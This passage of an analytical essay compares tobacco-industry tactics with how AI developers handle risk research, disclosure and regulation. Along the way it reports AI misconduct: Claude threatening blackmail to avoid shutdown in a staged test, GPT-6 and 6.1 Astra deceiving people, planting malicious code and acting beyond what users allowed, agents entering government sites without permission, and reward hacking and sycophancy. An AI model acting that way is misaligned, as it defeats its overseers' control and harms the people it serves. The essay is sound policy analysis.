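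Meta agreed to cap children's daily time on its apps, stop push notifications during school hours and check users' ages more reliably. The payment equals about a month of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The settlement ended the trial before the jury decided whether Meta had deceived the public, so there are no detailed findings like Judge Kessler's against the cigarette makers. The journalist Mathew Ingram argues that there is still no conclusive proof that Meta's products harm teenagers, or that the company was convinced they did and ignored it for revenue. The Los Angeles jury disagreed with him about what Meta knew, at least in one woman's case, but scientists are much less certain about the harms of social media than they were about those of cigarettes.

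### What the juries heard about the research

Internal research mattered in both trials because jurors could compare it with Meta's public statements. Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both, told CNBC that the company's findings seemed to contradict how it portrayed itself. In Los Angeles, the woman's lawyers said evidence of what the companies knew had swayed the jury.

Much of the damaging evidence in these cases was not formal research. A Meta user experience specialist allegedly called Instagram "a drug" and wrote "We're basically pushers" in a message that plaintiffs in the California suits obtained, according to The Markup's *'We're basically pushers'* (2026). In Oakland, a former Meta data scientist told the jury about an Instagram feature that reminds users to take a break. Two teenagers in a thousand used it. The witness said Meta rejected a proposal to switch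 it on by default because of the effect on its core metrics, according to Stanciuc's *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in* (2026). A company could close all its research teams and still produce such evidence, because its product staff send messages and count how many people use each feature.

New Mexico also gathered its own evidence. Its investigators went undercover on Meta's platforms to show that child predators were using them, and the state used work by Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University who studies Meta's safety features.

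### Whether the verdicts teach companies not to look

OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies had hired researchers to study AI's effects on users and publish the results. Vanian warned that, after the verdicts, these companies must consider whether to keep funding that work or suppress it. The National CIO Review's *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* likewise cautions that companies may examine harm less openly if their studies become legal liabilities.

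One reply is that Meta got into trouble for concealing what it knew and could have avoided this by telling people. The New Mexico case supports this reply well, since the jury penalized Meta for misleading the public. A deception claim requires a public statement as well as private knowledge. In the states' case, Gonzalez Rogers ordered the plaintiffs to identify before trial the statements they considered deceptive, according to the *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Warning people can also help a company defend against a failure-to-warn claim, as the tobacco lawyer Addison Yeaman recognized in 1963 when he suggested that a warning on the packet would help the companies in court.

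But the reply covers only part of the liability. The Los Angeles jury also found Meta negligent, and a company can be negligent in designing a product even if it publishes every study it runs. Publication might even help the plaintiff, who would no longer have to fight for the documents. The company can reduce this risk by fixing the problems its research finds, but in Meta's case that could mean getting teenagers to spend less time on Instagram. A company unwilling to fix them has a reason not to commission the study, whatever its publication policy.

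The law can hold a maker responsible for dangers it didn't know about but should have. That is harder to prove when outsiders can't do the research. In Northeastern Global News' *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube could be a turning point, experts say* (2026), Edelson says platforms have made the necessary data very difficult to obtain. She still welcomes the verdicts, because financial penalties give the platforms a reason to work out how to be safer. To do that, they would have to keep studying their users.

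Meta is not publicly known to have cut research because of the verdicts against it. Vanian's article appeared four days after the second verdict, too early to observe a response. The known restrictions began earlier or have other explanations. Meta stopped Project Mercury before both Haugen's leak and the federal litigation. Vanian dates the broader clampdown to the leak. The analyst in Tennessee testified five months after the verdicts, but he gave the leak as his reason for secrecy.

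Judge Williams's ruling is the best evidence that the law had some influence, since she found that the lawyers gave their advice to limit liability. If she is right, fear of being sued was already restricting Meta's research before any jury had ruled against the company, though the verdicts could make that fear stronger.

OpenAI and Anthropic, both newer than Meta, expanded their research on users after Haugen had shown how badly internal studies could embarrass a company. This is evidence against a simple rule that companies stop such research once it is exposed. But they expanded it before any jury had ordered a company to pay damages over such findings, and people who say chatbots harmed them are now suing AI developers too.

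## AI developers' public warnings of catastrophe

The heads of the leading AI companies say publicly that their technology might kill everyone, whereas cigarette executives denied for more than forty years that smoking killed people. Skeptics of the tobacco comparison cite this difference more than any other, because a company that volunteers such a warning seems unlikely to be hiding anything. How much the difference matters depends on why the executives give these warnings, and on whether the public can learn anything about a particular product from a warning about AI in general.

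### What the developers have said

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories. Executives from Microsoft and Google signed too, but Meta's leaders did not.

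Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a CBS *60 Minutes* interview broadcast in November 2025 that AI companies that kept quiet about the dangers could end up like the cigarette companies. He also called for more regulation and said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies were making decisions about AI, as Rogelberg (2025) reported in Fortune. Two months later he published a 38-page essay warning that superhuman AI could do civilization-level damage, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

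In September 2026, after a colleague resigned over safety, Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10 percent within a decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to get one. He considers the risk from existing models low (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*).

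Others have given similar or higher figures. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction, and Amodei has given a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". All these figures are personal judgements, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that among AI researchers a figure like 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

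### Reasons to think the warnings are sincere

Many people with no AI product to sell share the fear. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, signed the 2023 statement. In a 2022 survey, machine learning researchers typically gave AI progress a 5 percent chance of leading to extinction or a comparable disaster. The figure rose to 10 percent when the question was about losing control of advanced AI. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) cites the survey as a sign that the concern is not new. The survey also came before the executives' statement, so the executives did not invent the idea.

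Staff accounts of private conversations also suggest that the alarm is sincere. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned, wrote that many executives soften their language for the press but express fear in private. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Private views at the cigarette companies were also darker than public ones, but those companies publicly maintained that the danger was unproven.

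Hubinger's post was also strange publicity. Anthropic was weeks away from a planned stock market listing that could value it at around $2 trillion, and a senior researcher was telling investors that the company did not know how to make its future products safe. Axios notes that many people read the post as fear marketing anyway, while others saw it as a blunder.

The companies keep building the technology despite their warnings. Marks attributes this to commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* calls the situation "not hypocrisy but a trap", because a company that stops alone leaves the field to the competitors that worry least. This reasoning is coherent but very convenient, because a company that accepts it can believe almost anything about the danger and carry on as before. Sincere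 fear among its leaders is therefore a poor guide to what the company will do.

### Distraction from present harms

Some critics think the warnings work like distraction research, such as the tobacco industry's studies of pet birds. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives further examples. Tobacco companies also promoted research on the link between asbestos and lung cancer. The link is real, and asbestos companies had kept their own evidence of it quiet, so the research was worth doing. But it also gave people worried about lung cancer something other than cigarettes to blame. Coca-Cola has similarly funded extensive research on obesity and lack of exercise. The paper also cites a Facebook study that attributed political polarization more to users than to the company's algorithm.

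Kayser-Bril (2026), who works for AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI executives use talk of extinction to similar effect. He starts from the 1953 meeting at the Plaza Hotel, after which cigarette makers responded to unfavorable evidence by asking for more research. He says AI executives do something new by turning attention from current harms to possible future ones.

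Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. Government documents on AI risk from 2016 and 2021 did not mention the collapse of society. In early 2023 European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information. An open letter in March, signed by Elon Musk among others, called for a moratorium on new language models, and the extinction statement followed in May. By September the President of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the statement's words and praising voluntary rules that AI companies had designed. Kayser-Bril adds that none of the executives who called for the moratorium observed it, and that von der Leyen later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. He doubts that the executives planned any of this together and thinks it more likely that they noticed how well the story worked.

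Research on asbestos made cigarettes seem less to blame by offering another cause for a disease linked to them. The comparison with extinction warnings fails on this important point, because these warnings name a second harm from the sponsor's own kind of product and so make AI seem more dangerous. Such a warning can help a developer only by diverting politicians' attention from present harms.

Kayser-Bril shows that politicians began to talk about extinction, but not that they stopped acting on anything else. The European Union still passed the AI Act in March 2024. In its announcement, the Center for AI Safety called it "crucial" to address the harms people already feel, although the sentence the executives signed does not mention them. The broken moratorium is weak evidence too, since someone who wants every company to stop may see little point in stopping alone.

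The argument is harder to dismiss if it is narrowed to the claim that developers can choose which dangers they discuss. A debate about superintelligence doesn't require them to reveal anything about how their chatbots affect current users. Politicians might pay equal attention to both subjects and still know much less about the chatbots' effects.

### Rules that suit established companies

Other critics think the developers want regulation because it would protect them from competition. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) describes the theory that public alarm leads to new rules, which the established developers help write, and that compliance then becomes too expensive for newcomers to compete. Musk called the reaction to Coxon's resignation a "psy op" that people had prepared for a long time. The researcher Parker Thayer pointed out that people who fear extinction from AI had quickly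 amplified Coxon's post, and that some of their funding comes from Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who have both invested in Anthropic.

The shared funders are weak evidence. A donor who feared AI might well fund safety groups and also invest in the developer he thought most careful, and the two men explain their investments in roughly this way. Musk is not neutral either. He owns a competing AI company and has himself put the risk as high as 20 percent.

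If AI developers warned of catastrophe to shut out small rivals, they should favour rules that weigh heavily on small companies. But SB 53, the best-known law that Anthropic has supported, requires the largest developers to disclose how they assess risks. In its endorsement of the California law, which has been in force since January 2026, Anthropic praised the exemptions for startups and smaller companies. SB 53 would not shut out a small rival, though established developers could still gain from rules that match what they already do.

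### Demands for more evidence

Tobacco's older tactic of asking for more proof persists in the AI debate. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that waiting for strong evidence of harm before governments regulate AI sounds reasonable but can prevent that evidence from ever emerging.

Much of the evidence belongs to the companies, which can publish only what suits them. Some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory, and some have no precedent. Fear of lawsuits gives companies a reason not to write dangers down, as the Meta case suggests. If a government waits for proof under these conditions, the developers have little reason to supply it, and the government goes on waiting because it lacks proof.

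Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what a developer may do with an AI system, for instance by forbidding some uses. Process rules govern how the developer works, by requiring it to register its models, assess their risks or report accidents. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a good reason to delay substantive rules. But process rules produce information and cost relatively little, so ignorance is a reason to adopt them quickly.

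One paper prints three unattributed quotations and invites readers to guess the subject of each, to show how familiar the demand for proof is. One comes from a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress on tobacco, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from a 2024 letter by members of Congress about an AI bill. The quotations sound alike, but by 1965 the Surgeon General had already reviewed a large body of studies of smokers, while nobody in 2024 had data on mass casualties caused by AI. Similar wording can't show that the people asking for evidence about AI are insincere.

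The exercise shows that the AI industry has no single strategy. Casper and colleagues quote Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who wants to keep the existing rules until researchers understand what risks AI adds to those of other computer systems. According to Kayser-Bril, Meta's and YouTube's experts told a court in 2026 that the evidence against social media was too weak. The same company could even warn of catastrophe in speeches and object to a particular law because nobody has proved the danger.

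### General warnings and specific admissions

An AI developer's leaders could sincerely warn of extinction and still hide what they know about a product they sell. If a tobacco executive had warned in 1963 that modern chemistry might one day poison humanity, smokers would not have learned from the warning that nicotine was addictive.

A general warning covers the whole industry, so it gives customers no reason to switch to a rival. It mostly concerns future systems, so nobody can yet prove it wrong, and it may even make the technology sound impressive. Such warnings can still hurt developers, since plaintiffs now quote them in lawsuits, but a specific admission usually hurts more. If a developer reports how a named model behaved in a particular test, customers can go elsewhere and outside researchers can check the result.

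Microsoft's public concern about extinction in 2023 did not lead it to explain the failures of its own product. In February it released Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes became aggressive and threatened its users. Casper and colleagues write that Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them. Three months after the release, Microsoft executives signed the extinction statement. Bing Chat could not hurt anybody directly, and the company had no duty to explain what went wrong, but an explanation would have helped other researchers.

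Google's executives also signed. Timnit Gebru, a Google researcher, had lost her job in 2020 after refusing to retract a paper on problems with large language models. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that Google fired her, but Google said it had accepted her resignation.

Anthropic has released awkward findings about its own products. In one test, its researchers gave its model Claude control of an email account at an invented company. Claude found messages revealing that an employee was about to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reports that almost all the popular models Anthropic tested from other companies also tried blackmail, and that Claude stopped after Anthropic made changes.

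This admission is specific, and the cigarette makers' public statements contain no real parallel to it. However, it describes a staged test with an invented victim. Admitting that a chatbot had harmed real customers would take more candour.

### Conduct that could separate the explanations

Critics have accused Anthropic of "safety theater". Amodei answered that people can verify some of the company's claims now, while others depend on the future. Different motives could produce the same speeches, so outsiders have to judge those motives by the sacrifices the company makes, the laws it supports and the findings it releases.

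A company that believes its warnings should sometimes make sacrifices it could have avoided. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training in 2026 while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without permission. These steps are better evidence that the companies are sincere than any statement, though they followed incidents that had already alarmed the industry. OpenAI also told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

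A company's support for a law means more if the law would make the company do something new. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice passed. Anthropic supported SB 53, which required it to change relatively little because it already published most of what the law requires. In 2024 it had declined to support an earlier California bill, SB 1047, as drafted. Axios reported at the time that the bill would have made developers legally liable for how others used their models. Anthropic proposed changes, and after lawmakers amended the bill, the company wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs.

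Anthropic has still gone further than its main rival, OpenAI. It supported the AI safety provisions in a Massachusetts bill that OpenAI objected to, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Both companies published proposals for federal law in June 2026. Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse releases that failed testing, while OpenAI's would not let the outside evaluator stop a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

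The best way to test the theory that AI developers warn of extinction to distract from present harms is to look at which findings they publish. A developer with that motive would publish freely on hypothetical dangers and very little on harms to its current users. If it published unwelcome results on both, the theory would be hard to defend.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The publication made it possible to compare what the company was asking for in private with its public proposal. A spokesperson said the draft represented the proposals in the June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

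In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had called for governments to have the legal authority to "block or deter" dangerous releases. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

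Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and that the court would owe no deference to the department or to the outside evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not require the court to weigh the harm of not blocking it.

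Outside evaluators would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. But the evaluators would certify themselves and need no licence. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Anthropic's June framework (2026) listed evaluator licensing among the functions of federal law, so the draft is weaker on this point than the framework it supposedly represents.

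Anthropic's draft bill would override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53 and others that the company had backed. The main rival bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would do much the same. Anthropic's draft would go further by preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It would also give the Commerce Department no power to set standards later, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

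The word "imminent" fits badly with the danger that Anthropic's staff describe. Hubinger's estimate concerns a danger spread over ten years, from systems that mostly do not exist yet. By the time the government could prove to a court that such a danger was imminent, it might be too late to do much. The draft would thus subject the government to the kind of demand for proof that Casper and colleagues warn about. They would concede that blocking a model is a substantive measure, which can legitimately require a high standard of proof. The required evaluations and reports are process rules of the kind they recommend, but evaluators who choose their own standards may not produce good evidence.

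Anthropic had a reason to distrust government discretion. In June 2026 the Trump administration had effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's most capable models, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. A court hearing protects a company from an arbitrary order. Hashim sees the draft as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself after an erratic administration had singled it out, and he thinks the draft's provisions on security and on models that escape control are better than those in the FRONTIER Act. But fear of an arbitrary order does not explain why the draft would have a court hear only about the harm of blocking a model, or why it would let evaluators work without a licence.

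The draft does not fit the theory that Anthropic wants to shut out competitors, because cheap audits and weak enforcement would help a newcomer as much as an established company. It only partly fits the distraction theory, because it covers no present harm to users but explicitly leaves state child safety laws in force. It looks more like a company's ordinary attempt to limit regulators' power over it, which is compatible with sincere fear of the technology. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

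### Anthropic's changes to its safety framework

Anthropic's 2023 safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally committed the company to pause training if its safeguards failed to keep pace with its models. In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a third version that dropped this commitment. It argued that the world could end up less safe if one careful developer paused while others went ahead.

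Anthropic had warned about this kind of retreat. When it endorsed SB 53, it said that without the law developers could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes. According to *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025), it said in December 2025 that the law would ensure companies could not quietly abandon their transparency commitments. Two months later it gave up a commitment to pause, not one to transparency, and it announced the change openly, so this was not suppression. But the promise to pause was the part of the framework most likely to cost the company money, and such a promise is worth little if the company withdraws it when competition makes it expensive.

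The new version added regular public risk reports. In the August 2026 report, Anthropic still rated as low the risk that highly capable AI could carry out research by itself and cause a catastrophe. But it was less confident of this than before and saw "early signs of potential acceleration", Maxwell reports. Outsiders have limited ways to check such an assessment. Around the same time, the company said that foreign security bodies, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had not received its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.1.

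## Safety findings that raise the value of the product

A developer's motives for warning the public matter less if safety research is profitable. A cigarette maker that learned that its cigarettes caused cancer could expect to lose money by saying so. An AI developer that finds that its model deceives users may be able to fix the fault, and customers will pay for the corrected model. Skeptics of the tobacco comparison conclude that developers have a commercial reason to look for hazards, and often to disclose them.

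### Why Liggett never sold its safer cigarette

In principle, cigarette makers could have profited from cancer research too. A company that knew which substances in smoke caused tumours could have tried to remove them and sold the result. Liggett, the small company that later broke with the rest of the industry, made some progress towards this in the 1970s with Project XA. Its chemists added palladium, a metal catalyst, to the tobacco to make the smoke less carcinogenic. When they painted the condensed smoke on the skin of mice, it caused far fewer tumours than condensed smoke from ordinary cigarettes.

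Liggett never sold XA. James Mold, who had helped run the research, testified in a 1988 lawsuit that the company dropped it on legal advice, because marketing a safer cigarette would imply that the existing ones were dangerous. This is only one witness's account, and the federal government later failed to prove that the industry had deliberately held back less hazardous designs. But the legal risk he described was real, because a smoker with cancer could have shown a jury an advertisement for XA as proof of what Liggett knew about its other brands. The industry feared admitting addiction for the same reason. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* quotes a memo in which the industry's trade association called the claim that nicotine is addictive "the most potent weapon a prosecuting attorney can have".

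Tobacco companies did make money from smokers' fear when they could imply that a product was safer. They introduced "light" and low-tar cigarettes with hints of a health benefit, and millions of worried smokers switched to them without getting one, according to *Pathophysiological Impact of Cigarette Smoke Exposure on the Cerebrovascular System*. In 1984 U.S. Tobacco, which made most of its money from snuff, advertised its Skoal Bandits with the slogan "Take a pouch instead of a puff". New York's attorney general complained that this implied the pouches were safe, and the company agreed to stop. According to *Origins in the USA in the 1980s of the warning*, it could still give away tote bags at Yankee Stadium, but only with a sticker denying that the slogan implied the pouches were safe.

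An AI developer has less to lose than Liggett did by calling a new product safer. It replaces its models every few months, so the claim mostly reflects badly on a model it is about to retire. Users already know that chatbots make mistakes, so admitting to one reveals less. And a model that lies or ignores instructions is working badly, whereas a cigarette harms people even when it works as intended.

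### How safety work earns money

The best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that safety researchers helped develop. A language model first learns to predict text from a vast amount of writing, and at that stage it may answer a question with more questions. Human raters then pick the better answer from each of a set of pairs. A second model learns to predict the raters' choices, and the developer adjusts the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. The adjusted model follows instructions better and is less likely to produce abusive text.

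In 2022 OpenAI found that raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay by a trainee in the field, notes that researchers intended the method as an alignment technique, but that it made chatbots possible, which brought developers revenue and led to further work on more powerful models. People still disagree about whether the method made the world safer on balance.

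Businesses have a particular reason to pay for reliability, because a company that lets a model edit its software or write to its customers is harmed when the model makes things up or goes beyond its instructions. The essay suggests that developers could gain from a reputation as "the only safe lab", especially with corporate customers. It also gives the example of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to pass a test without doing the task. A method that reliably stopped this would remove a warning sign of worse behaviour and give programmers code that works.

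A reputation for safety helps a developer with more than sales. A developer that already has good safeguards can comply quickly when the law tightens, while its competitors catch up. It may also find it easier to hire and keep researchers, who are scarce and can move to a nearby competitor. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported that at least six safety researchers had left OpenAI within a few months, besides the two leaders of its main team for controlling future AI. One of the six, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had lost trust in the company's leaders.

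A reputation for safety can raise the value of a product even if it is undeserved. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says Anthropic marketed itself with a "veneer of safety" while paying too little attention to ordinary errors by its chatbot.

### Safety tests that mostly measured ability

If a model scores better on safety tests just because it is bigger, its developer can advertise ordinary progress as safety work. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues set out to measure how many tests allowed this. Most of these researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI.

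The researchers gathered the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each test to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then used a standard technique, principal component analysis, to find the weighted sum of the twelve scores that varied most across the models. This sum served as each model's ability score and accounted for about 71 percent of the variation among the models.

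They then ranked the models by ability and by their scores on each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation would be 100 percent if the rankings were identical, zero if they were unrelated and negative if more capable models tended to do worse on the safety test. For comparison, the correlation between two ability tests averaged 67.5 percent. The researchers counted anything below 40 percent as low.

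| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts correctly | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful conduct in text-based games | −49.9% |
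| Sycophancy | Does not simply repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

So several well-known safety tests mostly measured ability. QuALITY is on the list of safety tests because researchers used it in experiments on how people could supervise AI that knows more than they do. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, predicted many of the safety scores about as well as ability did.

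The choice of formula could also decide whether a model appears better calibrated, meaning that its confidence more closely matches its accuracy. Among language models, one common measure of calibration had a correlation of 20.1 percent with accuracy, and another had 95.5 percent. A developer that reported only the second could present a more accurate model as a better calibrated one. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for similarly reporting part of a bias test as a safety result. Scores on that part had a correlation of 76.8 percent with ability, and the test's designers had included it only to check that models could answer the questions.

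A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is safer, whatever the reason. The paper's criticism is that developers can take credit for improvements that would have happened anyway, and that researchers can spend time working on them. The paper does not show that any company set out to mislead.

The negative figures matter more for the comparison with tobacco. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of truth, got worse as models became more capable. Many users like to hear that they are right, so fixing sycophancy could make a product less popular, and the market may not reward a developer's safety research on faults like this.

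The models in the study are long obsolete, but newer ones also show that more ability does not guarantee better conduct. In September 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute reported on simulated tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), the model carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It invented identities to deceive software developers and slipped malicious code into public projects. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, though the institute's Robert Kirk said it also attacked targets it had described as real.

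### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

A finding that a model is dangerous can also advertise it, because the finding shows what the model can do. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead it gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems first.

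Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes software flaws that the model found. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and would have let an attacker crash any machine running it. Another was in a line of code in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated tools had tested that line five million times. The model also combined several flaws in the core of Linux to take complete control of a computer.

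There is strong evidence for reading this as precaution. The maintainers of those three programs had already fixed the flaws. For many flaws that were still open, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the details. The hash doesn't reveal the details, but once they are public, anyone can recalculate it and confirm that Anthropic had them in April. The company also committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In a later update, Anthropic wrote that Mythos had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and flagged 6,202 flaws that the model itself rated high or critical. Willison, an independent software developer who was not among the partners, found the risk credible and thought it was reasonable to delay release to give defenders a head start.

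But the announcement was also a very effective advertisement. In it, Anthropic reported that Mythos had scored higher than any previous model on a variety of coding tests. Some of the world's largest technology companies were trying the model, and once their free credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic also published a 244-page system card, its first for a model it was not selling commercially. The card was an unusually full disclosure, and it also gave potential customers a lot of information about what was coming.

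In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport argues that some early independent tests made Mythos look more like Anthropic's previous model tuned for a few benchmarks. He would discount nearly everything AI companies say about their own models until outsiders can verify it. This rule is sensible and could well lower estimates of how far ahead Mythos was. It does less to weaken the claim that Mythos was dangerous, because the repaired flaws were real whether or not another model could have found them.

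Nine weeks after the announcement, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out how quickly the company had gone from calling existing safeguards insufficient to selling a version to everyone. In Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, the business analyst Ben Thompson said the sequence made him sympathetic to cynics who call such warnings marketing. But Anthropic had said in April that it wanted to release models of this class once it had better safeguards, and Fable 5 came with blocks on hacking and sensitive biology. Outsiders could not easily tell whether the safeguards had improved enough in nine weeks or the company had become impatient.

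In a passage that Reece (2026) quotes, Thompson also wrote that he saw one restriction as a hard-nosed move to cut off competitors, while Anthropic's staff and admirers saw it as a regrettable safety measure. When US officials wanted Fable withdrawn, the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge argued that Anthropic gained more by objecting than it would have by quietly fixing the problem, because it came across as an underdog whose warnings the government now took seriously.

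Anthropic had reason to act as it did whether it wanted to be cautious or to promote its product, so the episode reveals little about its motive. The motive hardly matters for predicting what developers will do, since they can be expected to disclose dangers that make their models look powerful either way. By contrast, Brown & Williamson could not have impressed smokers by announcing how addictive its nicotine was. A developer is in a similar position with findings that have no commercial use, such as evidence that a chatbot puts people out of work.

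### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model had done poorly on alignment tests, and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI's researchers found the model more deceptive than earlier ones and more willing to go beyond what a user had asked, notably without checking back for directions.

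The model's fault was closely tied to its selling point. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. Jain said it had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence makes an assistant more valuable until it starts ignoring its limits.

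This finding hurt OpenAI commercially, which makes it better evidence than Mythos. The company lost a new product just before its annual developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson expected people to call the announcement a publicity stunt, but he noted signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. If so, such a stunt would have been a poor way to raise money.

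The loss was probably modest, though. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra only that month, and demand was so high that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan to save computing power (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A company that can't serve all its customers loses less by delaying a product that would attract more. OpenAI also kept the underlying model to build later versions on, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

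The timing also made caution easier. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models a week earlier, after disclosing that its AI agents had entered government websites without permission. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Releasing a less obedient model then might have hurt OpenAI more than shelving it. The decision is good evidence that a bad test result can stop a launch at OpenAI, but weaker evidence of what the company would do in a quiet month with a competitor ahead.

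This is even weaker evidence about disclosure. OpenAI confirmed the result after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it, so nobody knows whether the company would have volunteered it. Jackson contrasts the decision with OpenAI's handling of an incident where its agents accessed Australian government medical data, which the company apparently took weeks to tell officials about.

OpenAI has also reserved the right to lower its safety requirements. Fortune (2025) reported that, under its revised safety framework, the company might adjust them if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A safety finding raises the value of a product only if customers would rather wait for the safer version, and they may not wait if a competitor's model is already on sale.

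### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

Companies have less commercial reason to fund safety research on systems that don't exist yet, because it doesn't improve anything they can sell this year. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, when the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned.

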